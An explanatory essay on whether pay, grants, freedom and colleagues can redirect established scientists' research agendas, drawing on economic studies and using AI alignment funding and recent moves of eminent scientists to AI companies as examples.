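# Whether money can redirect the research agendas of top scientists

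## What it means to redirect a scientist, and what a funder can offer

Redirecting a scientist means bringing about a lasting change in the problems he or she works on. Governments, charities and companies try to do this when they think too few capable researchers study something they care about, such as opioid abuse, childhood brain tumours or, more recently, the safety of artificial intelligence. They can offer salaries, research grants, prizes, equipment, good colleagues or public honour. People who study science funding disagree about which of these are effective. The disagreement matters most for established scientists, meaning those with a recognised body of work and either secure funding or a secure post. The "top" or "elite" scientists are the most cited or most honoured among them, and they usually have the least need for what a funder offers.

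### Output, location, topic and persistence

Money might change how much a scientist produces, where they work, what they study, and whether they stay with a new subject after the payment ends. These changes are easy to confuse. A biologist given a larger laboratory may publish twice as many papers on the protein she has studied for fifteen years, which raises her output without changing her topic. If a university recruits a physicist by doubling his salary and he continues his existing research, only his location has changed. If a grant leads the biologist to study something other than the protein, her topic has changed, but this counts as redirection only if she is still working on the new subject after the grant ends.

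A scientist can also relabel existing work, describing it in the funder's terms and carrying on as before. Anyone who judges a programme by the titles of its grant applications will count relabelling as a success.

The economist Kyle Myers measured several of these outcomes together at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest single funder of biomedical research in the world. Researchers propose their own topics for the NIH's open grants, but for targeted grants the agency names a fairly narrow topic and typically reserves $2–3 million for the competition. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of budget limits unrelated to their work. The winners published more than the losers, and their publications were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects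 faded after four to five years. However, in his 2024 lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, Myers answers "yes" to the question of whether redirections persist, so the question is not settled.

### Who chooses the problem, and what scientists get for solving it

A company can tell its researchers what to work on, while universities mostly let them choose, and some economists treat this as the whole difference between the two. Azoulay (2024), in *Open Science as an Economic Institution*, describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein in which a university is in effect a promise that scientists may pick their own projects. A firm can make the same promise and pay lower wages in return. In the model, this is a good trade for the firm at the earliest stages of research but not near the end, when it needs one particular next step.

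Funders do not usually have the right to give orders to the university scientists they support, and neither do university deans or political officials. All of them have to change the incentives and then, as Myers (2016) puts it in *The Direction of Biomedical Science*, allow scientists to respond.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought scientists should choose their own problems. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he held that a scientist who has reached independence has no superior. Such a scientist looks for a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy, since either would waste his abilities, and judges its worth by the profession's standards: whether a result would be plausible, accurate, important to the rest of science, interesting in itself, and original. Polanyi expected central direction to bring science nearly to a standstill, because it would reduce the joint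 effort of many people to what one person at the centre could think of. He called the aim of steering science towards public welfare "impossible and indeed nonsensical". He based this argument on how research works, without measurements, and governments have kept trying to steer science.

The main reward in this system is credit, and most of the credit for a discovery is supposed to go to whoever makes it first, a rule called priority. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that the only property right left to a discoverer is the recognition of other scientists. That recognition helps scientists get other rewards. Stephan, in *How Economics Shapes Science*, lists tenure (a permanent university post), a job at a highly ranked university, a prestigious award and a higher salary among the possible rewards of choosing one topic over another, though a scientist risks getting none of them.

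Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured the advantage of being first in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database before publishing. They compared pairs of teams that had solved the same protein, each before the other's result was public. Stein (2024) reports in *Incentives in Science* that the team that came out first took about 54% of the pair's citations, while survey answers implied a share of 70%. The penalty for being second is therefore real but much smaller than people think. Scientists act on the loss they expect, so one who is considering a move into a busy new field may well overestimate the danger of arriving late.

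### Why alignment funders want established scientists

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers and users intend. Some of it is practical, such as testing whether a trained system has picked up an unintended goal, and some is theoretical, such as working out what can be proved about a system in advance. Many of its funders worry about AI existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. They want established scientists partly because the field has few settled methods, and someone who has solved hard open problems elsewhere might do it again. They also hope that famous scientists will attract students and collaborators and make the field more respectable.

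There is some evidence that star scientists keep other people working in a subject, though it comes from biomedicine and from what happened after stars died. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues started from 12,935 "superstar" scientists, 452 of whom died while still active in research, and followed the subfields those 452 had worked in. Azoulay reports that collaborators published much less there afterwards. Scientists who had never worked with the star published more, and most of them, according to Stein, were new to the subfield. Their papers were also disproportionately influential. If the same holds when a living star changes fields, which is a guess, recruiting one to alignment would bring collaborators along and might also make the field less inviting to outsiders with other ideas.

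The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a more general argument for redirecting scientists, with a model that Myers presents in the same slides. A scientist divides her effort between a technology that is profitable now and one that may become profitable later, if demand shifts. She gains from the later one only if nobody has overtaken her by then, but society gains even if someone has. Scientists left to themselves therefore put too little effort into the later technology, and the shortfall grows with competition. Alignment work aimed at systems more capable than today's roughly fits this model. On the other side, Myers adds that the difficulty of changing topic, disagreement about what will matter later, and skills or tastes that suit only one technology can keep scientists in an unfashionable field, which is useful if the field turns out to matter.

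### The offers

Personal salary goes to the scientist, while research funds go to the laboratory, where they pay for junior researchers, students and materials. The difference is large for a scientist who already has a laboratory. Grants also vary in duration, and Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a national sample of US professors how they weighed duration against amount. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it last a year longer. In a separate exercise, Myers and Tham offered each professor an imaginary grant of random amount and duration and asked what would change. Professors offered larger grants were more inclined to expand existing projects, and those offered smaller grants were more inclined to choose projects less related to their current work. The effects were small, with a 15–30% increase in a grant's amount or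 duration changing the chance of picking a given strategy by one or two percentage points. The grants were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a big grant with no topic attached will mostly fund the expansion of existing projects.

A funder can award a recognition prize for past work or announce an inducement prize in advance for solving a stated problem. Equipment and data matter most when a scientist cannot get them any other way. In AI, that means computing power and access to models. A funder can also offer good colleagues by gathering them in one place.

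A funder can also offer time free of other duties, though this is easy to overlook. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) reports that surveyed professors at major US institutions expected to spend an average of about 24 hours a week on teaching, administration and other work apart from research and fundraising. Professors who teach more tend to do less research, but the correlation is weak (−0.23 in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, 2023). Honours cost the least money to offer, but some come with funding. An appointment at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy American funder of biomedical scientists, brings both money and what Azoulay treats as a jump in status.

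### A decision rule

All of these offers can go into one sum. A scientist switches topic if

W + R + (I_new − I_old) > C(d) + F + S

where each term is what the thing is worth to the scientist, in money, over the life of the offer:

- W is the extra pay, including any prize money, weighted by the chance of winning it.
- R is the extra resources: research funds, equipment, data and free time.
- I_new − I_old is the difference in interest between the new problem and the old one, and it can be negative.
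- C(d) is the cost of relearning, which rises with the distance d between the two topics.
- F is lost freedom, and S is lost standing among the people whose opinion the scientist cares about.

Colleagues can work on both sides, since they make a problem more interesting and shorten the relearning. Honours offset S.

The rule combines two ideas from economics. The first is Scott Stern's model of scientists' job choices, as set out by Myers, in which a scientist's satisfaction with a job is the wage plus the value of the chance to do science, so more of one can make up for less of the other. The second is Myers's own account of targeted grants, in which scientists weigh the extra cost of adjusting against the extra payoff they expect. That adjustment cost seems high, because Myers (2020) concluded in *The Elasticity of Science* that even a small change of direction takes a substantial amount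 of expected funding.

Part of the penalty for changing field comes from how other people judge the newcomer. Researchers usually explain the penalty by the expertise, networks and reputation that an established scientist leaves behind, but *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) documents a similar penalty among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little of these to lose. A recommendation letter from somebody who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of it. This evidence is only suggestive and concerns beginners, but it points to a cheap way for a funder to help, which is to find someone in the new field who will vouch for the newcomer.

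In this example, whose figures are all invented, a foundation invites a tenured number theorist to work on alignment for five years. It adds $60,000 a year to her pay, so W, her total extra pay, is $300,000. It also offers a $1 million research grant, which she values at only $250,000 because she already has funding and can't spend the grant on herself. She prefers number theory and would pay $100,000 to stay with it. She would lose many months of papers while learning enough machine learning, a loss she values at $350,000. The foundation's reporting rules would reduce her freedom, which she values at $50,000, and other mathematicians' disapproval would reduce her standing, which she values at $150,000. The pay and grant, minus the $100,000 for her preference, are worth $450,000 to her. The other losses total $550,000, so she declines.

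| The offer | Gain | Cost | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $450,000 | $550,000 | No |
| Pay supplement rises to $85,000 a year | $575,000 | $550,000 | Yes |
| Problem lies closer to number theory, so relearning costs $200,000 | $450,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| She comes to prefer the new problem, by $50,000 | $600,000 | $550,000 | Yes |
| Higher pay, but the foundation must approve each project, so lost freedom costs $200,000 | $575,000 | $700,000 | No |

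The three versions that she accepts look the same on the day she signs, but she does not make the same choice in all of them when the five years end. By then the pay and grant have stopped, and she has already borne the costs of relearning and, let us suppose, of lost standing. Her choice now depends on how much she prefers one problem to the other and on what it would cost her to catch up with number theory again, say $50,000. If she came for the higher pay or the closer problem, she still prefers number theory by $100,000, so she goes back. If she came because she had grown to prefer the new problem, she stays. A high cost of return could also keep her there, so the distance between fields that makes scientists hard to recruit may also make them slower to leave.

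She could also accept the original offer, write a paragraph linking number theory to alignment, and change nothing else. She would receive pay and resources worth $550,000 for little more than the nuisance of the reports. Only her own scruples and the foundation's ability to recognize that her research hadn't changed could prevent this.

Most of the argument about moving top scientists is over which terms in the sum are large. Optimists about money think that W and R have been too small in most offers, and that a large enough offer would move almost anyone. Others emphasize F, because many scientists already accept lower pay to choose their own problems. Psychologists of motivation have suggested that payment may lower I_new, so that scientists paid to work on a question come to care less about it. Still others think scientists move mostly for interesting problems and good colleagues, and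 that money is needed mainly to bring the two together.

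## The case that enough money will move top scientists

Surgeons and lawyers change jobs for higher pay, and people who think money can redirect scientists expect scientists to do the same. Most funders have offered grants, which add little to a scientist's own income. On this view, scientists who stay with their old topics have never received a good enough offer. Proponents also argue that if a few people do a large share of the best work, a funder could pay one of them millions of dollars and still get good value, so it should keep raising its offer until somebody accepts.

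Some people worried about AI existential risk have proposed paying a few famous mathematicians, usually several million dollars each, to work on alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected the idea in *AGI Ruin* (2022) because he did not think that paying geniuses from other fields $5 million apiece would produce great alignment work. His doubt was about the work they would do, and they might still accept the money. Companies have already offered much more. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

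Patent records give some support to the claim about inequality. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, found that the median inventor's patents receive 11 citations over a lifetime, while the average for the top 1% of inventors is 1,019. Incomes differ less. In US data they cite, the median inventor earns $114,000 a year and an inventor in the top 1% by income earns $1.6 million. The most cited inventors are not necessarily the best paid, and citations are only a rough measure of value. Still, ratios of about 90 to 1 in citations and 14 to 1 in income suggest that the best inventors do not earn in proportion to what they produce. However, a funder who wants a star inventor to change topics cannot count on the same output, because the inventor received those citations for work on the old topic.

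### Taxes and star inventors

When an American state cuts its income tax, a scientist there takes home more money for the same job, so economists can use taxes to study pay separately from everything else. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) used patent records from 1977 to 2010 to follow star scientists, defined as those in the top 5% by number of patents over the previous ten years. Patents nearly always list the inventors' home states, so they could count the moves between each pair of states every year and check whether the flow changed when one state's taxes changed relative to the other's.

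Moretti and Wilson found that a 1% rise in after-tax income in one state relative to another raised the flow of star scientists towards it by about 1.8% in the long run. The flows showed no unusual trend before the tax changes and shifted gradually afterwards, as one would expect if taxes caused the moves. In 2006, New York cut its top income tax rate from 7.5% to 6.85%, which raised high earners' take-home pay by about 0.6%. They estimate that the cut brought the state a net gain of three stars a year, when it had 1,118. In the year before the cut, 66 had left and 66 had arrived, so about 94% stayed.

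This is good evidence that money moves some top scientists. Moretti and Wilson conclude that there are "enough firms and workers on the margin" for taxes to matter. A funder, too, needs to persuade only the people who are already close to moving.

However, the result does not hold for university scientists, whom alignment funders most often want. Moretti and Wilson found that stars in companies responded strongly to personal taxes, while those in universities and government showed no detectable response. They suggest that academics may care more about colleagues and prestige, and that high-tax states may fund their public universities better, which would hide some of the effect of pay. Professors might respond to a doubled salary even if tax differences are too small for them to notice, but company scientists did respond to the same small differences.

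Akcigit and colleagues studied inventors' moves between eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000. They compared the top 1% of inventors with slightly less successful ones in the same country and year. Both groups faced the same economic conditions, but the top group was much more likely to pay the highest tax rate, so any difference in their moves was probably due to tax. When the share of income that top earners keep after tax rises by 1%, the number of top foreign inventors in a country rises by about 1%, while the number of top domestic inventors who stay rises by only 0.03%. Part of the gap arises because most inventors live in their home country, so a few more or fewer hardly change the total. The foreign estimate is similar to an earlier one of 0.6 to 1.3 for foreign footballers in Europe, whom clubs can clearly attract with money.

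Two historical events also suggest that low taxes attract top inventors. A reform passed in 1986 cut the top US tax rate from 50% to 28%. Akcigit and colleagues compared the United States with a weighted mix of other countries that had resembled it before the reform, and found that the number of foreign superstar inventors rose far above the comparison, while the number of foreign inventors in the top 10–25% did not. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian inventors could emigrate freely, and the best of them went disproportionately to countries with low top tax rates, a pattern that had not existed before 1991.

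Akcigit and colleagues limited their main sample to company employees, so their results provide little evidence about professors. They also found that inventors were less sensitive to a country's tax rate when their company did much of its research there. One explanation is that these inventors value being close to the company's other research more than a tax saving.

### Changing place and changing topic

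Neither tax study measured whether people changed what they worked on. An inventor of memory chips who moves from New York to Texas presumably keeps inventing memory chips. Akcigit and colleagues estimated what an inventor could earn in a country partly from how well his field matched its strengths, which assumes that he takes his field with him. Under the decision rule set out earlier, such a move requires no relearning. The tax studies therefore measure how scientists respond to pay when one of the largest barriers to redirection is absent, and Myers's work on NIH grants suggests that this barrier is high even for small changes of topic.

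Proponents reply that a large enough payment can outweigh whatever a scientist would lose by changing research agendas. This is arithmetically correct, but no refusal can count against it, because someone can always say that the offer should have been larger. The claim is informative only if it includes a specific amount.

*菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts the total pay of senior scientists at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $1.5 million a year, against $150,000 to $350,000 for tenured professors. It gives no source, so these figures are only a rough guide. Suppose the invented number theorist from the earlier example earns $250,000 a year and a company offers her $500,000. Over five years she would gain $1.25 million, nearly twice the $650,000 she would lose in interest, relearning, freedom and standing, so she would accept without any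 grant.

The mathematician in the earlier example would go back to number theory once the pay stopped, so a funder who relies on pay alone may have to keep paying as long as it wants the work done. Similarly, in Moretti and Wilson's estimates, a state keeps gaining star scientists only until relative taxes change again.

### Professors who left for AI companies

Moves from universities to companies are closer to what alignment funders have in mind, because the employer changes and the work may change too. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports a count by the finance researchers Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who found that 221 AI professors in North America accepted industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) updates the series, with 42 departures in 2018 and 33 in 2019. Of the 33, 28 had tenure, so job security did not keep them at their universities.

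These counts show that companies can hire established academics, but not what persuaded the academics to move. They leave out the pay offered and the professors who turned it down. The academics counted already worked on AI and went to companies that work on AI, so most had little to relearn.

Whether these professors changed topic is a separate question. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that AI researchers in industry publish less than those in universities but receive twice as many citations on average. For future research, it proposes comparing the content of each person's papers before and after joining a company with the papers of similar researchers who stayed in universities, which would show directly whether the move redirected their research.

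Hiring professors away also has a drawback for anyone who hopes that a star will attract students. Gofman and Jin found that a large rise (one standard deviation) in departures of tenured AI professors reduced by 13% the number of students from the same university who later founded AI companies. This finding is about founding companies, not research, but students who lose a teacher probably lose some research training too.

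### Eminent scientists who moved in 2025 and 2026

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is the closest example of what alignment funders hope for. On 23 July 2026 he won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, for work connecting number theory and geometry, and announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, he regards AI safety as the most important question of our time and thinks a machine learning laboratory is the best place to work on it, but he did not cite pay as a reason for the move.

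He had also turned to the subject before he took the job. The year before, he had co-written a paper classifying the ways AI could kill most or all of humanity. The newspaper profile *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (Globes, 2026) reports that he had stopped supervising graduate students who did not work on AI and moved his own research away from number theory and algebraic geometry. OpenAI's offer gave him a new employer and better means to pursue a question he had already chosen.

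AI also made his old problems less attractive. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports that he waited for years to see whether the technology was serious, then watched it solve problems he might have worked on himself. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes his fierce drive to win throughout his career. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argues in *Requiem for a Field?* that AI has made competitive problem-solving much less appealing, and that a Fields medallist has already won the biggest prize. In the terms of the decision rule, the value of staying had fallen without any funder paying for it.

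Money may still have helped. Woit notes that a Fields Medal brings well-paid university offers with complete freedom, and that OpenAI pays a great deal more. The Globes profile, by contrast, argues that mathematicians are not driven mainly by money, or they would not have become mathematicians. Neither remark is evidence about Tsimerman's motives. People tend to give reasons that reflect well on them, so his silence about pay does not prove it was unimportant. The order of events is better evidence, since his interest in the problem came before the job.

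The move also had drawbacks for Tsimerman. He told an interviewer that much of his identity was still tied to being a mathematician, and that he felt a kind of grief as AI solved the old problems. Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* reports that many mathematicians saw his choice as a betrayal, and that some thought he should not have received the medal. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared the appointment to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. Tsimerman still expects to use his mathematical skills. He wants to build stricter tests in which a model cannot carry out certain operations until some other condition holds, which he admits is much easier to say than to do. He is on leave from the University of Toronto, and the podcast TOE describes his departure from academia as temporary. It is too early to say whether he will stay with alignment.

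Other recent moves involved less change of subject. In December 2025 the number theorist Ken Ono gave up a tenured chair at the University of Virginia to become founding mathematician at Axiom Math, a student-founded company that applies AI to mathematics. 虎嗅网 attributes moves like his to a mix of computing power, private data, less administrative work and pay. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2026. In his public statement, as quoted in Financial Express' *Nobel Laureate John Jumper quits DeepMind for Anthropic*, he gave no reason beyond having spent nearly nine years at the company and wanting to recharge.

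Noam Shazeer's career fits less well with the view that money is enough. He co-invented the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. Google reportedly spent $2.7 billion on a deal with Character.AI, the company he had co-founded, and he became co-lead of Google's Gemini model. Less than two years later he left for OpenAI, saying the team there had attracted him. He may also have received a higher offer, which would be consistent with the view that money is enough. But funders can't assume that even a very large payment will secure a lasting commitment.

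### Offers that bundle pay with other things, and the people who refuse

When a company hires a scientist, it offers a package of salary, computing power, colleagues and usually a new problem. 虎嗅网 puts the computing cost of a single large AI experiment at tens of millions of dollars, far more than a typical university research group can spend in a year. Nobody can tell from a scientist's move to a company which part of the package persuaded them. The tax studies avoid this difficulty, but only by looking at moves in which the work probably stayed the same.

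Supporters of this view can reply that it matters little in practice whether scientists move for pay, computers or colleagues, because a funder with enough money could offer all three. This reply is strong for a company with its own models and hundreds of researchers. It is weaker for a foundation, which can rent computing power but would need years to assemble a comparable group of people. The reply also changes the claim, because the money no longer works by making the scientist richer.

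People who refuse are harder to find, because newspapers report on a medallist who joins OpenAI but seldom on one who ignores a recruiter's email. When Altman described Meta's bonuses, he added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far, but he had an obvious interest in saying so, and several OpenAI researchers joined Meta in the following weeks. Some mathematicians would probably refuse any sum. Scientific American describes an essay by Max Weinreich calling for total opposition to AI in mathematics, and a blog post by Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student, arguing that mathematicians have a moral duty not to collaborate with AI companies, though neither writer is known to have received an offer.

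A low rate of acceptance might not matter to a funder who needs only five people and can ask a hundred. But the five who accept would tend to be people who already cared about the problem, worked close to it, or had lost interest in their old field, and some of them would have come for much less. The funder would get the researchers it wanted but would still not know whether the large sums had been necessary.

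## The case that scientists would rather have freedom than pay

Many university professors could earn more in a company but chose a job that lets them pick their own problems. Some economists conclude that losing this freedom (F in the decision rule) matters a lot to scientists, and probably more to the best ones. If so, a funder who sets the topic takes away something that scientists accept lower pay to keep.

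The gap between university and company pay does not by itself show that scientists would rather have freedom than pay. University and company scientists do different work, and one group may be more able than the other. To learn what freedom is worth to scientists, an economist needs to know what the same person could earn with it and without it.

### Biologists with several job offers

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, made this comparison among biologists who were looking for permanent work. Most held postdoctoral posts, the temporary research jobs that usually follow a doctorate. He surveyed them between June 1998 and June 1999, reaching them through four American research institutions, two job fairs and a website where biologists posted their résumés. The survey drew reports of 223 offers from 107 biologists. After he removed jobs that involved no research and people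 with only one offer, he had 66 biologists with 166 offers. They were about 34 years old on average, and the average salary on offer was a little over $60,000.

For each offer, Stern asked about the salary, whether the employer would let the scientist publish, how strongly it encouraged publishing, and whether the scientist could continue projects begun as a postdoc.

He compared several offers to the same person because differences in ability distort simple comparisons of salaries between people. For example, a much sought-after biologist might be able to earn $100,000 at a company that forbids publishing or $75,000 at one that allows it, while a less sought-after biologist could earn $60,000 or $45,000. Each would give up a quarter of the higher salary to publish. But if the first takes the job with publishing and the second takes the job without, a survey of employees will record $75,000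 for the scientist who can publish and $60,000 for the one who can't, making it look as if freedom raises pay.

Stern found this distortion in his own data. When he compared offers across different people, salaries were about 3% higher in jobs that allowed publishing, a difference that was not statistically significant. When he compared only offers made to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less. Pay for similar jobs varied by more than this from person to person. He estimated that a biologist at the 75th percentile of the group could expect nearly 40% more than the median biologist.

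In 2004 Stern published a revised version based on 164 offers to 66 people. Williams (2015) puts the discount in that version at about 20% in *Scientific workforce*, her MIT lecture notes. According to the abstract of the published *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, the result holds even when university jobs are excluded, but it still depends on comparing offers to the same person.

Publishing could be worth more to these biologists than the discount. A company may profit from letting its scientists publish, because contact with other researchers helps it learn of discoveries sooner. If it shares some of that profit with its scientists, their pay goes up. Stern's estimate is therefore the value of publishing to the scientist minus the scientist's share of the company's gain. For a biologist who valued publishing at $25,000 a year and received $5,000 of the gain, the discount would be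 only $20,000.

However, the estimate depends on the few job offers that forbade publishing. Only 123 offers had enough detail for the salary analysis in the 1999 version, and over 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so about a dozen at most forbade it. Stern himself recommends caution because the sample is small.

### What the discount is worth in salary

For a biologist with a $60,000 offer from an employer that allows publishing, a discount of 20% to 25% means that an employer that forbids it would have to offer $75,000 to $80,000 to be equally attractive. The right to publish is therefore worth $15,000 to $20,000 a year to this biologist.

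If the invented number theorist from the earlier example earns $250,000 a year, then at a 20% discount she would want $312,500 a year to give up this kind of freedom. That is $62,500 more a year, or $312,500 more over five years. In the foundation's original offer, lost freedom cost her only $50,000 in total, and a pay supplement of just over $80,000 a year would have persuaded her. With the higher figure, the supplement would have to be over $132,500 a year. This calculation applies an estimate for young biologists to a tenured mathematician, so it only indicates how much could depend on F.

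### Why it costs more to set the topic at a university

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, started from Stern's result in building the model mentioned earlier, which treats a university as a promise to let scientists choose what they work on. A research project has several stages, and it pays off only if every stage succeeds. At each stage a scientist can work on the project's next step or on something else. Scientists learn which they would enjoy more only after they have seen the problem.

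The model needs only a few quantities. R is what a scientist could earn outside research, α is the chance that the scientist will prefer the project's next step, and z is the cost to the scientist, in money, of doing the less attractive work. A university lets its scientists choose, so it can hire them for R. A company makes them work on the project whether they like it or not. It has to pay

R + (1 − α)z

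because the order will go against a scientist's wishes with probability 1 − α.

In return, the company can be sure that the work gets done. Let p be the chance that a scientist working on the project succeeds, and V the value of success. The company's expected gain is pV − R − (1 − α)z. The university's is αpV − R, since its scientists work on the project only when they want to. Subtracting one from the other gives

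(1 − α)(pV − z)

so it is better to give orders only if pV is greater than z, that is, if the expected value of the work is more than the scientist's dislike of it.

Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages succeed. At the last stage, salaries hardly matter compared with that sum. At the first stage, if there is a one in a thousand chance that all the stages will succeed, the project is worth only about $10 million. It may then be better to hire scientists at $100,000 each and let some of them work on other things than to pay them $200,000 each to stay on the project.

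A foundation that supports university scientists is in a worse position than either employer. It can't give orders, so it has to offer a bonus to whoever works on its topic. Aghion and colleagues point out that a company can get every scientist onto a project for less. A company hires scientists before they know whether they will like the work, so the extra pay only has to cover their average loss. The foundation's bonus has to persuade scientists who already know they would rather do something else, so it must cover the whole of z, and it also goes to scientists who would have chosen the topic anyway. If z is $40,000, α is one half and basic pay stays at R, the company pays each scientist $20,000 extra and the foundation pays each $40,000.

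Aghion and colleagues doubt that companies can easily get around this by promising freedom. In their basic model, a company cannot bind itself to leave its scientists alone, because it can still force their choice of research after hiring them, for example by buying equipment that suits only one kind of experiment. They suspect universities can make this promise credibly because non-profit status gives administrators less reason to spend effort directing research. The same doubt applies to a foundation that promises freedom but reviews its grants every year.

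Funders also have a reason to want scientists to have this freedom. In an extension of the model, the work that scientists prefer may start a new line of research. A company may drop such a line because it would lose money at company salaries, even if it would be worth pursuing at university salaries. This matters most in a young field such as AI alignment, where nobody is sure which line will succeed.

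The model also contains an argument for letting funders set the topic. Aghion and colleagues assume that scientists tend to enjoy the same kinds of research. If nearly all of them find a neglected problem dull, a funder who lets them choose will get almost no work on it.

### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

Stern's discount is an average, and scientists vary a great deal. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) used data on more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work.

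Some scientists would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money. But among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, over a third would give it up for no extra pay. People who cared about recognition from other scientists or about contributing to society wanted more money to give it up, while people who cared more about money would accept less.

In an earlier study, *The Price of Silence*, Roach and Sauermann (2011) asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for research jobs at companies that differed only in their rules on publishing. The difference between a person's two answers is the price that person puts on publishing. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden. Those who valued it mainly as a way to get other jobs asked for less to give it up than those who wanted to advance knowledge.

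Scientists who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, asked for more money to give up publishing. Even when they could publish, they asked for higher salaries than other scientists. This is compatible with Stern's result, because Stern compared two jobs for the same person, while Sauermann and Roach also compared different people. Suppose a star graduate would accept $100,000 with publishing and $135,000 without it, while a classmate would accept $85,000 either way. A company that allows publishing saves $35,000 on the star, but still pays the star $15,000 more than the classmate.

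A funder therefore can't expect to hire a leading scientist cheaply by offering freedom, since the best candidates want both freedom and high pay. It can also expect restrictions to cost it the most when it hires the people it most wants. Companies that prefer secrecy could hire people who care little about publishing, but Sauermann and Roach warn that these people will tend to be less able. They think a company is unlikely to recruit top scientists unless it lets them publish.

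### From young biologists to established scientists

All of these results come from people at the start of their careers, and it is hard to say which way that biases the results. A young biologist may accept a lower salary in order to publish as an investment in getting a better job later, and Williams notes that Stern's study doesn't rule this out. A tenured scientist has less need of that investment and might give up the freedom to publish for less money.

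On the other hand, professors are the people who stayed when others left for companies. Aghion and colleagues argue that Stern could only observe scientists who were willing to consider both kinds of job. Suppose some scientists would move to a company for 25% more pay and others would not move for any salary. The second group would have no company offers in the data, and the measured premium would still be 25%. Such a group would be consistent with Moretti and Wilson's finding that star scientists in universities did not detectably respond to state taxes, although that result has other explanations. But some tenured professors have left for AI companies, so not everyone who stayed in a university belongs to the second group.

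Another objection is that people may not do what they say in a survey they would do. Sauermann and Roach asked about imaginary jobs, so respondents could say they would never give up publishing without having to act on it. Stern's evidence is better because he studied offers that companies had really made, and both studies found that many scientists value publishing. A later study by Roach and Sauermann also used real job applications and offers, to compare startups with established companies. ESMT Berlin (2023) reports that so many people wanted to work in startups that these companies could pick the most talented applicants. Wanting to work in a startup is different from wanting the freedom to choose a research topic, but it is further evidence that able scientists care about more than salary.

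The most important objection for redirection is that the freedom to publish is only part of the freedom to choose a problem. A foundation that pays for alignment research usually wants the results published, but it wants to control the topic. Stern has two measures closer to the freedom to choose a problem, and both give weaker evidence than his main result. Just under half of the job offers let scientists continue their earlier projects. These offers paid less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after he controlled for the type of employer. He also asked people to rank their offers by pay and by freedom to choose projects, and only 16 of 53 ranked their best-paid offer highest for freedom. Better-paid offers still tended to rank lower for freedom after he controlled for other features of the jobs, though the evidence became marginal when he left out university posts.

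There is fairly good evidence that young scientists will accept less pay if they can publish, and weaker evidence that they will do so if they can choose their topic. Nobody in these studies asked established scientists how much they would want to be paid to work on someone else's problem for five years. Myers's work on NIH grants comes closer to that question. He found that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change direction slightly, but that money compensates them for relearning as well as for lost freedom.

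### What scientists do with money that has no topic attached

If scientists value freedom so much, a funder could give them money and let them choose their projects. The question is whether they would do anything new with it. Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two and strongly advised him to drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH funded him anyway, and he put almost all his effort into the third project. It worked within four years and led to a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize. Capecchi later wrote that he would have lost his NIH funding if he had failed to get strong data in time.

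This story appears in *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), which compares NIH grantees with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to test whether more scientists would take such risks if failure had milder consequences. An NIH grant usually lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project with results defined in advance. Hughes chooses people instead of projects. Its appointments usually lasted five years, and it typically renewed them at least once. The first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their appointment kept some funding for two more years.

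These rules follow a theory by Gustavo Manso. A scientist can keep using a method that works or try a new one that will probably fail at first. If early failure ends the funding, the safe choice is to keep the old method. If the funder tolerates early failure and rewards success only in the long run, it makes sense to try the new method first and go back to the old one if it doesn't work out.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended mainly on the NIH. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes scientists in funding, career stage, highly cited papers and other respects. They also compared each scientist's work before and after the appointment.

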